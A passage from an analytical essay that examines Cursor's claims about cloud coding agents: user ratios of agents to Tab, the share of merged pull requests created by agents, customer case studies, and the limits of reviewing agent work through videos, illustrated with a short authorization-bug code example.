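| Developer corrects a cloud agent twelve times | Yes | Only between corrections | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, if she can keep up |
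| Several people steer one agent in Slack | Yes | Each of them, most of the time | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |

The laptop case is a problem for any definition based on location. A developer who lets an agent run commands freely on her laptop while she sleeps has delegated the work as fully as any user of a cloud agent, though her arrangement is more fragile. When Willison reviewed OpenAI's Codex app, its scheduled jobs could run only while the laptop had power. Cursor itself has made location less useful as a distinction by letting customers run cloud agents on their own computers, which could include a Mac under the developer's desk.

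Duration is only a slightly better test, because a slow model can take an hour to do what a fast one does in ten minutes. Nelle contrasts turn-by-turn tasks, which take 30 seconds to three minutes, with delegated tasks, which take three minutes to three hours, and says some runs have lasted three days without human intervention. For runs that long, Cursor requires the user to agree on a plan first. Nelle recommends spending a few hours on the plan, so a three-day run can need more of the developer's attention than an afternoon of short prompts.

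Agents began testing their own work in the second era, when they ran test suites and corrected their mistakes. Cloud agents can also use the finished program, so they can find more kinds of mistakes, and the developer has a better reason to leave them unsupervised. She can then start other agents, which is largely why agents work in parallel.

That leaves the developer's absence as the property that matters most. A useful test is how much work the agent can finish between human decisions. By that test, the overnight laptop run belongs to the third era, while the cloud agent that needs twelve corrections belongs mostly to the second, even though it runs on a remote machine.

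The Slack thread is harder to classify, because whether it counts as autonomous depends on whether one measures the agent's independence or each person's workload. Samantha Whitmore told Latent Space that much of Cursor's development now happens in such threads. One person starts an agent, a colleague adds context, and the agent can tag someone else who knows the code. It replies only when somebody mentions it. A designer who makes one comment about a button has delegated the rest of the job. But the agent may receive a new correction every few minutes, much as in a turn-by-turn session. Five people reading the thread could also spend more time on the task between them than one developer would have spent alone.

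A single session can span more than one of Cursor's eras, because Cursor 3 lets a developer start an agent on her laptop, move it to the cloud when she leaves, and bring it back to edit the code herself. Cursor classifies work as "cloud agent" work by the machine it ran on, so its figures count a bug fixed with one prompt the same way as a task in which the agent needed a dozen corrections.

### How much steering cloud agents get

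Cursor has published data on cloud-agent conversations from June 2026, apparently counting only those that people started. It grouped the conversations by length and reported how many in each group opened a pull request and how many of those pull requests were merged.

| Length of conversation | Opened a pull request | Share of those that merged | Merged pull requests per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
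| One turn | about 33% | 67% | about 22 |
| 12 or more turns | over 80% | 59% | at least 47 |

The last column is the product of the other two. If each conversation opened at most one pull request, a long conversation was more than twice as likely as a one-turn conversation to end in merged code.

Developers chose which conversations to continue, so it doesn't follow that eleven more prompts double the chance of success. Some people ask a cloud agent a question, read the answer and leave. Suppose 55 of every 100 one-turn conversations are like this, and the other 45 are requests for a change, of which 33 lead to a pull request. The agent would then succeed on 73% of the requests for code, not far below the rate for long conversations. Developers also give up early on hopeless attempts and persist with promising ones. A pull request can also make a conversation longer, because it invites comments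 that the developer then answers.

The lower merge rate of long conversations is just as ambiguous. Developers may have needed more turns because the tasks were harder, or the agents' code may have got worse as the conversations got longer. To measure the effect of follow-ups, Cursor would have to encourage a randomly chosen group of developers to send more of them, then compare that group's results with other developers' results on similar tasks.

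Per prompt, however, one-turn conversations did better, producing about 0.22 merged pull requests. Conversations of at least 12 turns had a merge rate of 59%, so they can't have produced more than 0.05 per prompt, even if every one of them opened a pull request. That fits the idea that delegation saves attention, although the longer conversations may well have dealt with bigger changes. The comparison also assumes that each turn is a prompt from a person. Cursor feeds CI failures and reviewers' comments into the conversation as follow-ups, and its definitions of the two rates don't specify whether these count as turns.

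Cursor does not give the number of conversations in each group, which would be the most useful figure for judging Truell's thesis. If four fifths of the conversations had one turn and the rest had 12 or more, the long ones would still produce about a third of the merged pull requests. Nelle described something in between, telling Latent Space that when the first video wasn't quite right, the work was often ready after two or three follow-ups. The code editor company Zed found an average of 7.6 turns across 2 million sessions with the agents in its editor. If the two companies count turns in the same way, a cloud agent that needs 12 turns gets more steering than a typical agent in an editor.

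### Waves, levels and a slider

About a year before Truell's post, the veteran programmer Steve Yegge divided the same history into six waves. His *Revenge of the junior developer*, published by the coding-tool company Sourcegraph, begins with traditional programming in 2022, followed by completions in 2023, chat in 2024 and coding agents in early 2025. Yegge predicted "agent clusters", in which each developer runs many agents at once, for the second half of 2025, and "agent fleets", in which agents supervise other agents, for early 2026. He also expected clusters to move development into the cloud, because a desktop computer could not run dozens of agents.

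Yegge therefore anticipated the core of Truell's argument, but his dates were early. In February 2026, Truell described something close to Yegge's clusters as only just beginning. Yegge had allowed that he might need to add six months. His waves overlap, as Cursor's own products did, which fits the evidence better than a sequence of eras. He was much too optimistic about the gains, estimating that each wave from chat onwards would be about five times as productive as the one before, whereas Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured a gain of 17% for autonomous agents.

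The entrepreneur Dan Shapiro uses six levels, numbered zero to five, instead of dates. Willison (2026) summarises them in *The Five Levels*.

| Level | Name | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes code with suggestions, or pastes in snippets from a chatbot |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant pieces and reviews them fully |
| 2 | Junior developer | Works alongside the model and reviews every line |
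| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full time, most of it written by AI |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans while agents do the work |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Designs a system that turns specifications into software, and reads none of the code |

Truell's most advanced colleagues plan and delegate as at level 4, but still review code as at level 3. Nothing in his post reaches level 5. Willison had met a small team that worked at that level, later revealed to be at the company StrongDM, whose members never looked at the code and put their effort into tests and simulations. Nelle and Robbins say Cursor is heading towards "self-driving codebases", in which agents merge their own changes, release them and watch for problems. Shapiro's scale distinguishes this from what Cursor does now, whereas Truell's third era could cover both.

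Shapiro modelled his levels on those for self-driving cars, which describe what the human driver still has to do. At level 3, for example, the car drives itself but the driver must be ready to take over. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, has long criticised this approach. His article *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* argued that it was misleading and might have encouraged a careless attitude to Tesla's driver assistance. Shapiro's scale has a similar weakness, because a developer can move up it by being less careful. If two developers use the same agent on the same project, and one reads every change while the other merges whatever arrives, the second is closer to level 5.

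Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, offers a third picture, an "autonomy slider" that the user sets to suit the task. In Latent Space's notes on his talk, Cursor's slider runs from Tab, through two commands for larger requests, to agent mode. Cloud agents would extend it further. A developer might use Tab to label the delete button, work turn by turn on the rules for erasing old projects because she has to keep making decisions, and give the image bug to a cloud agent. She would switch between Truell's eras several times a day.

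A scale can describe that morning but doesn't measure how common it is. Truell's forecast is about software development as a whole, so it could come true even if every developer still used Tab occasionally. Testing it would require recording how far each piece of work got without human help and what share of the finished software it made up.

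## Agent users overtaking Tab users

Truell measures the end of the Tab era by the number of users rather than the amount of work done. In March 2025, Cursor had about 2.5 Tab users for every agent user. By February 2026, it had two agent users for every Tab user, and agent usage had grown more than 15-fold in a year.

The number of agent users per Tab user therefore rose fivefold in eleven months, from 0.4 to 2. The ratio could have risen because more people used agents or because fewer used Tab, and only a fall in Tab use would mean programmers were giving up Tab.

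### Who counts as a user

gu-log and InfoQ both repeat the ratio without defining a "user". Someone who asks an agent one question a month might count, or Cursor might require daily use.

It also matters whether someone who uses both tools counts twice. In August 2026, Cursor's status bar showed each customer separate daily figures for Tab and for agents. One customer, unable to find any documentation, asked on the company's forum, *What do Agent AI Stats (Today) and Tab AI Stats actually measure?* Cursor evidently tracks both activities for the same person, so it could easily have counted her in both groups. It could also have counted her only in the group for the tool she used more. In that case, she would have changed groups if her agent use rose from 40% to 60%, even if she still used Tab every day.

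If Cursor counted people who used both tools in both groups, the ratio gives only a rough range for the share of users who still used Tab. Assuming everyone used at least one of the two tools, Tab users made up a third of the total in February 2026 if nobody used both, and half if every Tab user also used agents. In March 2025, the range was 71% to 100%. Tab's share fell by about half under either assumption.

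Karpathy commented on Truell's chart on 27 February. Blockchain.News' *Cursor Usage Shift* (2026) reports that he described it as a ratio of Tab requests to agent requests, which would mean it measures activity rather than the number of users. That is hard to reconcile with Cursor's other figures. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025, and Cursor had roughly a million daily users that December. With twice as many agent requests as Tab requests, the average user would have sent an agent about 800 prompts a day, or 80 if Tab traffic had since dropped by 90%. The figures are more plausible if every step in an agent's loop counts as a request, but gu-log and InfoQ both give the ratio in users, which is the more believable reading.

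Karpathy saw the chart as part of a progression from no AI to Tab, then to one agent, parallel agents and perhaps teams of agents. He thought the best setup kept changing as models improved, and that programmers would miss out on useful help if they moved too slowly and create chaos if they moved too fast. He advised spending 80% of the time on a setup that works and 20% trying the next one. A developer comfortable with a single agent in February 2026 who followed that advice would have done most of her work in Truell's second era and only experimented with the third.

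### Whether Tab use declined

If the 15-fold growth was in users, the number of Tab users would have tripled during the year in which agents supposedly replaced Tab. For every 100 agent users in March 2025, there were 250 Tab users. A year later, those 100 agent users would have become 1,500, and with twice as many agent users as Tab users, there would have been 750 Tab users.

Truell's word is "usage", though, which could also mean requests. Total requests grow when more people use agents and when each person uses them more, so many combinations multiply to 15:

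| Growth in agent users | Growth in requests per agent user | Agent users now | Tab users now | Change in Tab users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | None | 1,500 | 750 | Tripled |
| 10-fold | 1.5-fold | 1,000 | 500 | Doubled |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 500 | 250 | None |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 300 | 150 | Fell by 40% |

Tab lost users only if the number of agent users grew less than fivefold. gu-log illustrates the reversal with 2.5 million Tab users in both years, while agent users rise from one million to five million. This is the break-even case in the third row, and it fits the 15-fold figure only if each agent user also made three times as many requests. That much growth per person is plausible, since Cursor later reported that AI edits per developer had nearly tripled since the first week of January 2026.

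Cursor's overall growth gives a rough way to choose between the rows. Assuming the overlap between the two groups stayed about the same, Tab lost users only if Cursor's total number of users grew less than about twofold. Annualised revenue was $200 million in March 2025, according to Sacra's *Cursor bets on developer augmentation*, and had reached $1 billion by December. If the number of users only doubled in that time, average revenue per user rose 2.5-fold. That is possible, since Cursor was selling more to companies and not all its users pay, but the number of people using Tab probably rose.

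Truell can fairly say that agents became the main way people used Cursor, but his figures don't show programmers abandoning Tab. Tab could even have had more users than ever. Cursor's own staff had moved further away from Tab than its users had. When Latent Space's host mentioned being given a Cursor Tab key and joked that it would end up in a museum, Nelle agreed and said that people at the company now call typing out code "hand coding".

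### Defaults, newcomers and departures

Truell attributes the reversal to better models, and the timing fits. But the ratio could also have changed for reasons that have little to do with how well agents write code.

Cursor made the agent its default mode in February 2025, just before the first point in Truell's comparison. Sacra's *Cursor Shifts to Agentic IDE* describes this as moving the product from a side-panel assistant into the main workflow. Some people who had used that panel to ask questions may have become agent users just by continuing to type there. The new default can't explain the whole reversal, because Tab still had many more users a month later. But people who updated late or returned after a break would have seen the agent first.

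Cursor has also designed its interfaces to push people towards delegation. Nelle told Latent Space that an early version of the web interface for cloud agents let people open and edit files. The company removed this feature partly because it found that people left more to the agent when they could do less themselves. Someone who works only in that interface can't become a Tab user. Cursor 3's agent-centred interface came out after the post, so it didn't contribute to the reversal, but it will affect any later count.

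New customers could have reversed the ratio even if existing users kept their habits. If 400 people who used only agents joined the original 100 agent users and 250 Tab users, agent users would lead by 500 to 250. Cursor's customers did change during this period. At the end of 2024, it had about 360,000 paying customers, most of them individual developers. A year later, Contrary Research put the number of businesses using it at 50,000. Truell told Anthropic that people with no engineering background could now build tools for their own work. An accountant who asks Cursor for a program that sorts invoices isn't editing code herself, so she has little use for Tab's predictions of her next edit.

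Users leaving Cursor could also have changed the ratio. Changkun Ou, a developer who went back to VS Code, described how a coding tool can lose people by suggesting too much or changing their workflow before they see the benefit. If many Tab users felt the same and left, agents' share would have risen without anyone adopting them. But keen agent users could also leave for rivals such as Anthropic's Claude Code. gu-log cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Claude Code was already behind 4% of public commits on GitHub. Any who switched disappeared from Cursor's count, so its ratio may understate how far programmers in general had moved to agents.

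To separate these causes, Cursor would have to follow the people who used Tab in March 2025 and report how many still used it a year later, how many had added agents, and how many had left. Cursor has this data, and those three numbers would be better evidence of whether programmers changed their habits than the ratio is.

### Evidence for the second era

Latent Space introduced its interview by saying that cloud agents had overtaken the traditional editor at Cursor. Truell's ratio doesn't support that claim, because it also counts developers who steer their agents at every step. It is good evidence that the second era has arrived, at least among Cursor's customers, but it can't show how many of them have entered the third.

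Eric Zakariasson, a Cursor employee, gave a more direct estimate in a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarises. He placed most adopters around levels two and three of Shapiro's six levels, where developers still work alongside the agent or review its code full time. He put his own work mostly at level four, where he delegates a task and looks at the result before deciding how much of the code to read. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but his modest estimate is easier to believe because Cursor would like its customers to be further along.

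### How much the heaviest users do

The ratio counts occasional and heavy users equally. In *The asymmetry of token consumption*, an article for Cursor, Hollick measured use over four weeks in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The top 10% of users used nearly two-thirds of the tokens. If their share was 65%, the average user in that group used about 17 times as many tokens as the average user outside it.

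Cursor also used the Gini coefficient to compare this inequality with income inequality. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Tokens, AI-generated code and spending on Cursor were all distributed more unequally than income is in any country. The top tenth's 65% share of tokens implies a coefficient of at least 0.55 (0.65 − 0.10), even if usage was equal within the top tenth and within the rest.

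In its Developer Habits Report for spring 2026, Cursor found a similar gap in code output between the top 1% of developers and the median active user. QOSHE's *AI Coding Power Users Are Churning Out 46X More Code* (2026), a repost of a Forbes article, reports that the top group produced 46 times as many AI-generated lines a day. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* gives weekly figures of about 700 lines for the median developer, 9,000 at the 90th percentile, and between 30,000 and 40,000 at the 99th.

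A developer at 46 times the median gets about 32,000 new lines a week. To read them all in a 40-hour week, she would have to read 800 lines an hour and do nothing else, so she almost certainly merges code she hasn't read or throws much of it away. The Pragmatic Engineer asks whether these developers are starting new projects, writing code that an existing library could supply, or using extra tokens to climb a leaderboard. It also asks whether they produce 45 times as many bugs. Cursor's line counts don't show any of this, and a program that does the same job in fewer lines is usually better.

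Token use is also a poor measure of output, because about 90% of the tokens Cursor uses are input, mostly existing code and documentation that the agent reads. Someone who uses many tokens may just have a large codebase, or an agent that keeps rereading it.

### How many people run agents in parallel

Running agents in parallel is closer to what Truell means by the third era. As noted earlier, 86.6% of the most engaged users had started a chat while at least one other agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the 90th percentile (the "p50–p90 band"). The relative gap is wider for chats started while at least two other agents were running. Hollick found that 40.4% of the most engaged group had done this, compared with 3.1% of the p50–p90 band.

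Starting a second agent while the first was working counted even if a person did it only once in four weeks. So about three-quarters of the people in that band, who use Cursor more than the typical customer does, never did it in that time.

Hollick doesn't give the share of all users who ran agents in parallel, but we can estimate it from his figures. His charts label the most engaged group as the top 1%. If parallel use never falls as engagement rises, the share who ran at least two agents at once was between 25.2% and 86.6% for users between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and between zero and 25.2% for the bottom half. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of 13% to 31% of all users. For three or more agents, the range is 2% to 7%.

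The contrast between the groups is also partly a result of how users were grouped. In a related chart, Cursor ranked users by the tokens they used in its agent panel, and found that 81% of power users had used subagents on 29 June 2026, against 15% of the median band. Each extra agent uses tokens, so people who run several tend to rank higher. If Hollick ranked users in the same way, his figures reflect both keen users' preference for parallel agents and the large number of tokens those agents use.

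Hollick suggests that today's most engaged users may show how everyone else will eventually work. Truell's forecast depends on something like this, though less than the user counts suggest. He is predicting what share of the work cloud agents will do, and a small group that produces most of the code could raise that share considerably. But heavy users may also have different jobs from other users. Even among users between the 90th and 99th percentiles, Hollick found parallel agents more common in Go and TypeScript work than in HTML or CSS. He thinks this way of working may be easiest where an agent can run tests and respond to the results with less help. A designer adjusting the spacing on a page has to judge the result by eye, and adding a second agent doesn't speed up that judgment.

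Some people who run agents in parallel aren't delegating much either. A developer might ask one agent how the billing code works while another fixes a bug, and watch both.

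## The share of merged pull requests created by cloud agents

Truell's other figure measures finished work instead of users, and it counts only cloud agents. In February 2026, these agents created 35% of the pull requests that Cursor merged into its own code. Most of the rest came from developers working with or without an agent's help.

The share excludes all pull requests that Cursor rejected or abandoned, so it would be the same however many agent pull requests were discarded. daily.dev, summarising a CNBC report, left out the word "merged" and wrote that agents generated about 35% of Cursor's pull requests, which would be a different number. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a survey of agents' public work on GitHub, found that 66.4% of Cursor's pull requests there were merged. At that rate, cloud agents would have had to open about 53 pull requests for 35 to be merged. If 90% of the others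 were merged, the remaining 65 would have required about 72, and agents would have opened 42% of the total. Cursor would then have discarded 18 agent pull requests for every 35 it merged.

### Three misreadings

A week after Truell's post, the blog jasonmoon-dev (2026) reported that agents created about 35% of all pull requests "on the Cursor platform", which would include the company's customers. But Truell's figure covers only Cursor's own staff. Cursor has not published the equivalent share for its customers.

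gu-log called the 35% "one-third of production code". A share of pull requests can be far from a share of code, because a pull request can change two lines or two thousand. If the average cloud-agent pull request had 50 lines and the average for the rest was 200, cloud agents would have written 12% of the code. With averages of 400 and 100, they would have written 68%. Cursor's own engineers blur the same distinction. Hogan and Saripalli report that cloud agents create more than half of the merged pull requests, then conclude that the agents author "a majority of the code we ship", which doesn't follow.

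gu-log also wrote that AI did this third of the work entirely, from defining the task to testing the result. But a developer normally describes the task, may correct the agent several times, and decides whether to merge. In a talk covered by AI Engineer's *Building your own software factory* (2026), Zakariasson said that only parts of Cursor's product and organisation operate fairly autonomously.

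Shares measured since February probably include some changes that nobody asked for individually, so this misreading may now be slightly closer to the truth. In March, Cursor launched Automations, which start cloud agents on a schedule or in response to events such as a bug report. Cloud Doctor, the agent that maintains Cursor's virtual machines, also opens pull requests to fix them.

### The other 65%

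The remaining 65% can include pull requests written entirely by agents, because a developer may have a local agent write every line on her laptop. Truell says agents write nearly all the code of Cursor's most advanced developers, so agents could have written anything from about a third of the company's merged pull requests to almost all of them.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing this work. According to Amplifying, some agents act through the developer's own account and leave no public trace. It adds that counts of pull requests opened by cloud services miss work done on developers' machines.

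The share can therefore rise without AI writing any more code. If a developer who finishes ten pull requests a week with a local agent moves six of them to cloud agents, her cloud share rises from zero to 60%, even though agents wrote all the code before and after. That would support Truell's claim that the third era is replacing the second, provided she also stopped steering those six jobs. It would not be evidence that machines had taken over work from people who wrote code by hand.

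Cursor has not explained how it classifies a pull request that a cloud agent began and a developer finished. It says engineers at the analytics company Amplitude often work this way, starting new ideas with a cloud agent and moving the work to their own computers when they want closer control.

### From one in ten to more than half

Cursor has updated the figure in posts by its engineers.

| Date | Cloud agents' share | Pull requests covered | Source |
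|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Roughly one in ten | Merged to Cursor's monorepo | Hogan and Saripalli |
| February 2026 | 35% | Merged internally at Cursor | Truell |
| May 2026 | More than 40% | Merged to Cursor's monorepo | Ma |
| July 2026 | More than half | Merged to Cursor's monorepo | Hogan and Saripalli |

A monorepo is a single store of code that holds many of a company's programs. Truell's wording could include code that Cursor keeps elsewhere, so his 35% may not be exactly comparable with the other rows. The overall rise, at least fivefold in about seven months, is the most dependable part of the series because the December and July figures come from the same post and chart.

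Daily News' *Cursor AI Reports 56% of Merged Pull Requests Now Generated by Cloud*, an unsigned digest, gives a precise figure of 56% and attributes it to a Cursor announcement without linking to one. The digest gives the same starting point of 10% in December and describes the same work on the agents' computers as Hogan and Saripalli do. The 56% is probably the exact value behind their "more than half", but "more than half" is the figure Cursor's engineers put in writing. When Cursor announced a product called Projects in September, it reported how many more pull requests its users merged but gave no newer share for cloud agents.

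The share rose fastest just before Truell's post, climbing about 25 percentage points in roughly two months. It then took about five months to rise another 20. Cursor may also have been slow to update its publicity, since Anthropic advertised a talk by Nelle and Robbins on 6 May with the figure "30%+", while Ma gave a figure of more than 40% that same month.

Hogan and Saripalli's chart shows the share over the previous seven days, and one large project can change a weekly figure a lot. Lindh, in *Introducing Projects*, mentions migrations, in which a team replaces one technology with another throughout its code, that took a few hundred pull requests each. If Cursor merged 1,000 pull requests in a normal week, 350 of them from cloud agents, a migration that added 200 more from cloud agents would raise their share from 35% to 46% (550 of 1,200) until the migration ended. One migration can't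 explain a rise that lasts seven months, but a single week's figure could easily be several points too high or too low.

### Extra work or the same work

The share also doesn't show whether Cursor produces more than it used to. In a hypothetical example, the company merged 100 pull requests a week in December, of which cloud agents created 10 and everyone else 90. The agents' share then rises to 56%. If everyone else still creates 90 a week, those are now 44% of the total, so the total has grown to 90 ÷ 0.44, or about 205. If the total is still 100, everyone else now creates 44.

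| What happened | Cloud agents | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| All the growth is extra work | 115 | 90 | 205 |
| The total rises by 30% | 73 | 57 | 130 |
| Cloud agents only replace other work | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The share is 56% both in the second row, where output has doubled, and in the last, where it hasn't changed. Cursor could show which row is closest to its own case by publishing its weekly total of merged pull requests and the number of developers behind it.

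Nelle predicted extra work when he told Latent Space that he expected the next big gain to come from running more agents at once rather than from each person and model working faster. Lindh reports that people at Cursor who are new to Projects merge 30% more pull requests. A 30% rise across the company would put it in the third row, where about half of the cloud agents' additional pull requests replace work previously done elsewhere. Employees who mainly use Projects merge six times as many, though Lindh doesn't specify whether the comparison is with their own earlier output or with their colleagues'. These employees probably have the most suitable work, such as a migration, which involves hundreds of small, similar jobs.

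An outside comparison also points to some extra output. DX's *AI tooling benchmarks* (2026), based on 219 companies, found that merged pull requests rose more among daily users of Cursor than among users of any other tool between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The comparison includes local agents as well as cloud agents, and companies may have changed which developers they gave Cursor to. Some of the growth in cloud agents' share at Cursor is very likely extra work, but the 17% that Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured for autonomous agents is a reason to doubt that all of it is.

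### What one pull request is worth

All these calculations give every pull request equal weight, so the tooltip on the archive button counts as much as a redesign of the billing system that a developer submits as a single pull request.

The same work can be submitted as one pull request or many. Blair McAlpine, an engineer at the online wholesale marketplace Faire, wanted a tool that would let colleagues try out any proposed change in a temporary copy of the company's website. He used Cursor to draw up a plan in which each step was a separate pull request, then gave the plan to a cloud agent. Cursor reports that the agent worked for two hours and opened five pull requests. Splitting the work this way is good practice because small changes are easier to check than one large one, but it also means the tool counts as five pull requests instead of one.

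If agents split their work more finely than people do, their share of merged pull requests rises. For example, cloud agents might do two of ten equal-sized jobs and open five pull requests for each, while developers do the other eight and open one for each. The agents would then create 10 of the 18 pull requests (56%) while doing a fifth of the work.

However, pull requests have been getting bigger across the industry. The table compares three datasets. Half of all pull requests are smaller than the median, and three-quarters are smaller than the 75th percentile.

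| Source | Measure | Start | End | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile | Median lines changed | 57 (March 2025) | 110 (March 2026) | 93% |
| DX | Median lines | 44 (July 2025) | 72 (June 2026) | 64% |
| Cursor | 75th percentile, lines added | About 126 (January 2025) | 345 (May 2026) | About 174% |

The first row comes from Greptile's *The State of AI Coding* (2026), which uses data from the company's code-review service. The second comes from DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, although the rise in size from 44 to 72 is only about 64%. In Cursor's figures, pull requests of 1,000 lines or more also grew from 8% to 13.8% of the total. In Cursor's more recent index, the median pull request size has more than doubled since the first week of January 2026.

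Growth on this scale makes it unlikely that splitting work into smaller pull requests explains most of the general rise in their number. That may not be true of Cursor's own code, because the company hasn't published separate pull request sizes for cloud agents and everyone else. If the agents' pull requests are larger than average, they wrote a larger share of the code than their 35% share of merged pull requests.

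DX treats size as one measure of quality and observes that AI tends to generate more lines of code. More lines don't necessarily mean more value, and the same was true for Cursor's heaviest users.

### Cursor as a test site

Few companies are as well placed as Cursor to use cloud agents. Its engineers build the product, so when an agent keeps failing, they can fix the cause themselves or ask a colleague to. They also have a professional interest in making the product work, and may give an agent jobs that would have been quicker to do by hand.

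Cursor has changed its own code and tools to suit the agents, and Hogan and Saripalli say this made wider use of them possible. They suggest that other companies first ask whether agents have the tools and data that a developer has, whether they can find written instructions for how the developers actually work, and whether they can test the most important parts of the product.

Cursor's products also suit cloud agents. Much of the company's work is on an editor and a website, which an agent can test by opening them, clicking through them and recording the screen. An agent that changes a medical scanner's software can't test the change by running a scan.

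Price is another difference between Cursor and its customers. On the November 2026 version of Cursor's benchmark, the average task cost $10.51 with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 31 cents with the smaller Haiku 5.5, at list prices. A developer who gives agents ten such tasks a day would spend about $2,200 in a month of 21 working days with Fable 5.2, and $65 with Haiku 5.5. Cursor also has to pay for outside models and servers, but it doesn't pay the retail price of its own service. Its staff's heavy use also helps test the product, while a customer has to justify the bill by the code alone.

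Cursor's 35% share, which later rose to more than half, shows that a working software company can accept that many of its changes from cloud agents and keep releasing a product that many people pay for. Sceptics in 2025 could reasonably have doubted this. Cursor's share is closer to an upper limit for software companies than to an average.

### Faire and Amplitude

Cursor's customer stories are the best available check on whether its experience transfers to other companies. According to a Cursor story that Plushcap's *May 2026 Summaries* (2026) dates to May, Faire doubled the number of pull requests it merged each week. Faire was a difficult case because it keeps its website code separate from its server code, each part has its own internal packages, and agents need different Amazon passwords for them. Cursor's agents inspected each part and produced a setup that Faire's engineers could edit.

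Faire now starts more than 2,000 agent runs a week without anyone typing a prompt. The agents investigate bug reports in Slack, repair pull requests that fail CI, and label each pull request by risk and size so it gets the right kind of review. Many of these runs don't produce a pull request of their own, so the 2,000 isn't a count of changes.

The most striking result is Faire's migration away from MobX, a library that keeps track of an application's data. Faire's engineers built a system called Swarm that lists every use of MobX in the code and assigns them to cloud agents. When one agent's pull request merges, Swarm starts the next. Cursor says the migration would have taken a full team 18 months and that a single engineer now coordinates it. The 18 months is an estimate, since Faire never did the migration by hand. Plushcap says in its summary that the migration shrank to "a few months",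 but Cursor gives no completion date in its account.

The migration also makes the doubling harder to interpret. Swarm turns one project into a long series of pull requests, which raises the weekly count until the project ends. If Faire used to merge 500 pull requests a week and now merges 1,000, of which 200 belong to the migration, the number from its other work would have grown by 60%, which is still a large gain. Cursor doesn't say how much of the increase came from Swarm or which period it used for comparison. Faire had also already been running cloud agents on its own system.

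Amplitude reports that its weekly production commits have tripled since it adopted cloud agents. The number of commits is even easier to increase than the number of pull requests, because one pull request can contain many commits. Some of Amplitude's agents run every hour to replace more than 20,000 instances of outdated layout code, and each small replacement can add to the commit count.

Much of the increase in Amplitude's commits probably appears under engineers' own names, either because they work faster with local agents or because Amplitude credits some of the cloud agents' work to the people who requested it. According to the story, Cursor has become "a top 3 contributor" to Amplitude's code by number of commits, which suggests that at least one person still commits more. If commits went from 100 to 300 a week and cloud agents made all 200 of the extra ones, they would account for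 two-thirds of the total and be far ahead of any employee.

The Faire and Amplitude stories show that companies other than Cursor can get a lot of merged work out of cloud agents. However, Cursor chose both stories, and neither includes a comparison group or a count of defects. They also don't give the share of merged pull requests that cloud agents created, so readers can't tell whether either company is near Cursor's 35%.

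### What Cursor could publish

Cursor could make its share much more informative by adding a few numbers that it probably has or could collect:

- The weekly total of merged pull requests and the number of developers, which would separate extra output from substitution.
- The share of each group's changes that Cursor later reverted (removed from the shared code), and the number of defects that users or monitoring systems traced to them.
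- The hours people spent describing tasks, correcting agents and reviewing results.
- The type and size of each task, with migrations and automatic repairs separate from new features.

Data on hours and task types would be most useful together. If cloud agents created 56 pull requests that each took a developer 20 minutes, and the other 44 took four hours each, the agents' 56% of pull requests would take up about 10% of the developers' time. The agents might be saving a lot of labour, or they might be getting the easy jobs, and only a comparison of similar tasks would show which.

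Defects and reverts should be getting easier to track. Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* announced a Cursor product in September 2026 that monitors each change after release, compares the system's behaviour before and after, and flags the suspected change when something gets worse. Depending on the customer's settings, it can also prepare a pull request to revert that change.

Reverts created by cloud agents would inflate the current figure. Suppose cloud agents create 35 of 100 merged pull requests, five of those are faulty, and other cloud agents create the five pull requests that remove them. The agents have now created 40 of 105 merged pull requests, so their share has risen from 35% to 38%, even though five of their changes have been removed from the shared code.

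## Reviewing demonstrations as well as code

Catching a faulty change before merging it takes less work than reverting it later, but somebody has to examine the change first. Truell assumes that artifacts such as videos, logs and live previews make this quick. *The Factory Model*, an essay on the engineer Addy Osmani's website, describes the developer's new job as "defining outcomes and reviewing results" instead of working line by line.

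Nelle gave Latent Space an example of how videos can save time. Cursor can send one prompt to several models so that the developer can keep the best attempt. If four models each return a 700-line diff, reading all 2,800 lines at ten lines a minute would take more than four and a half hours, while watching four 20-second videos would take 80 seconds. Even if none of the attempts is right, the developer can see which one is worth continuing. Nelle said Cursor's staff use the feature a lot more now that it comes with videos.

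He also said that in the mornings he starts about ten agents, watches the first video when it arrives, and within two minutes either begins the merge or sends the agent back with a correction. At that rate, he could review all ten in 20 minutes.

### What a video leaves out

Suppose the team asks a cloud agent to make the delete button work. The agent's video shows it pressing the button, and the project disappears from the list. The code on the server might look like this:

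```python
def delete_project(user, project_id):
    project = find_project(project_id)
    project.delete()
```

Anyone with an account could delete anyone else's project by sending the server its number, because nothing in the code compares the user with the project's owner. A safe version has one more check before the last line:

```python
    if project.owner != user:
        raise Forbidden()
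```

Both versions would produce the same video because the agent logs in as the owner. A developer who reads the diff might notice the problem, although a missing line is harder to spot than a wrong one.

Poor structure doesn't show up on screen either. The agent might have copied the rules for erasing old projects into a new file instead of reusing them. Both copies work until someone changes the number of days in one but not the other.

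The video also leaves out the cases the agent didn't try. If the button should behave differently for owners, colleagues and guests, and for active, archived and shared projects, there are nine combinations, and the video covers one. The agent could film all nine, but it also chooses what to film, so if it has misunderstood the request, its test may contain the same mistake as its code. A live preview is more useful than a video for this because the developer can try any case that worries her. Logs can reveal errors that never appear on the screen.

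Reviewers can also miss mistakes in a diff. The checkbox Whitmore got instead of a toggle switch is obvious in a video but easy to miss in several hundred lines of code. She uses videos mainly to check that the agent understood her, and often still wants to review the code afterwards. Nelle also treats a video as a starting point and still expects people to read the code.

### Bugbot and the overloaded tests

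Cursor's staff also rely on Bugbot, the company's automated reviewer, which reads pull requests and comments on likely bugs. Whitmore said they tell one another to address all its comments. According to Nelle, people learn to wait for Bugbot after merging two or three bugs that it had already found.

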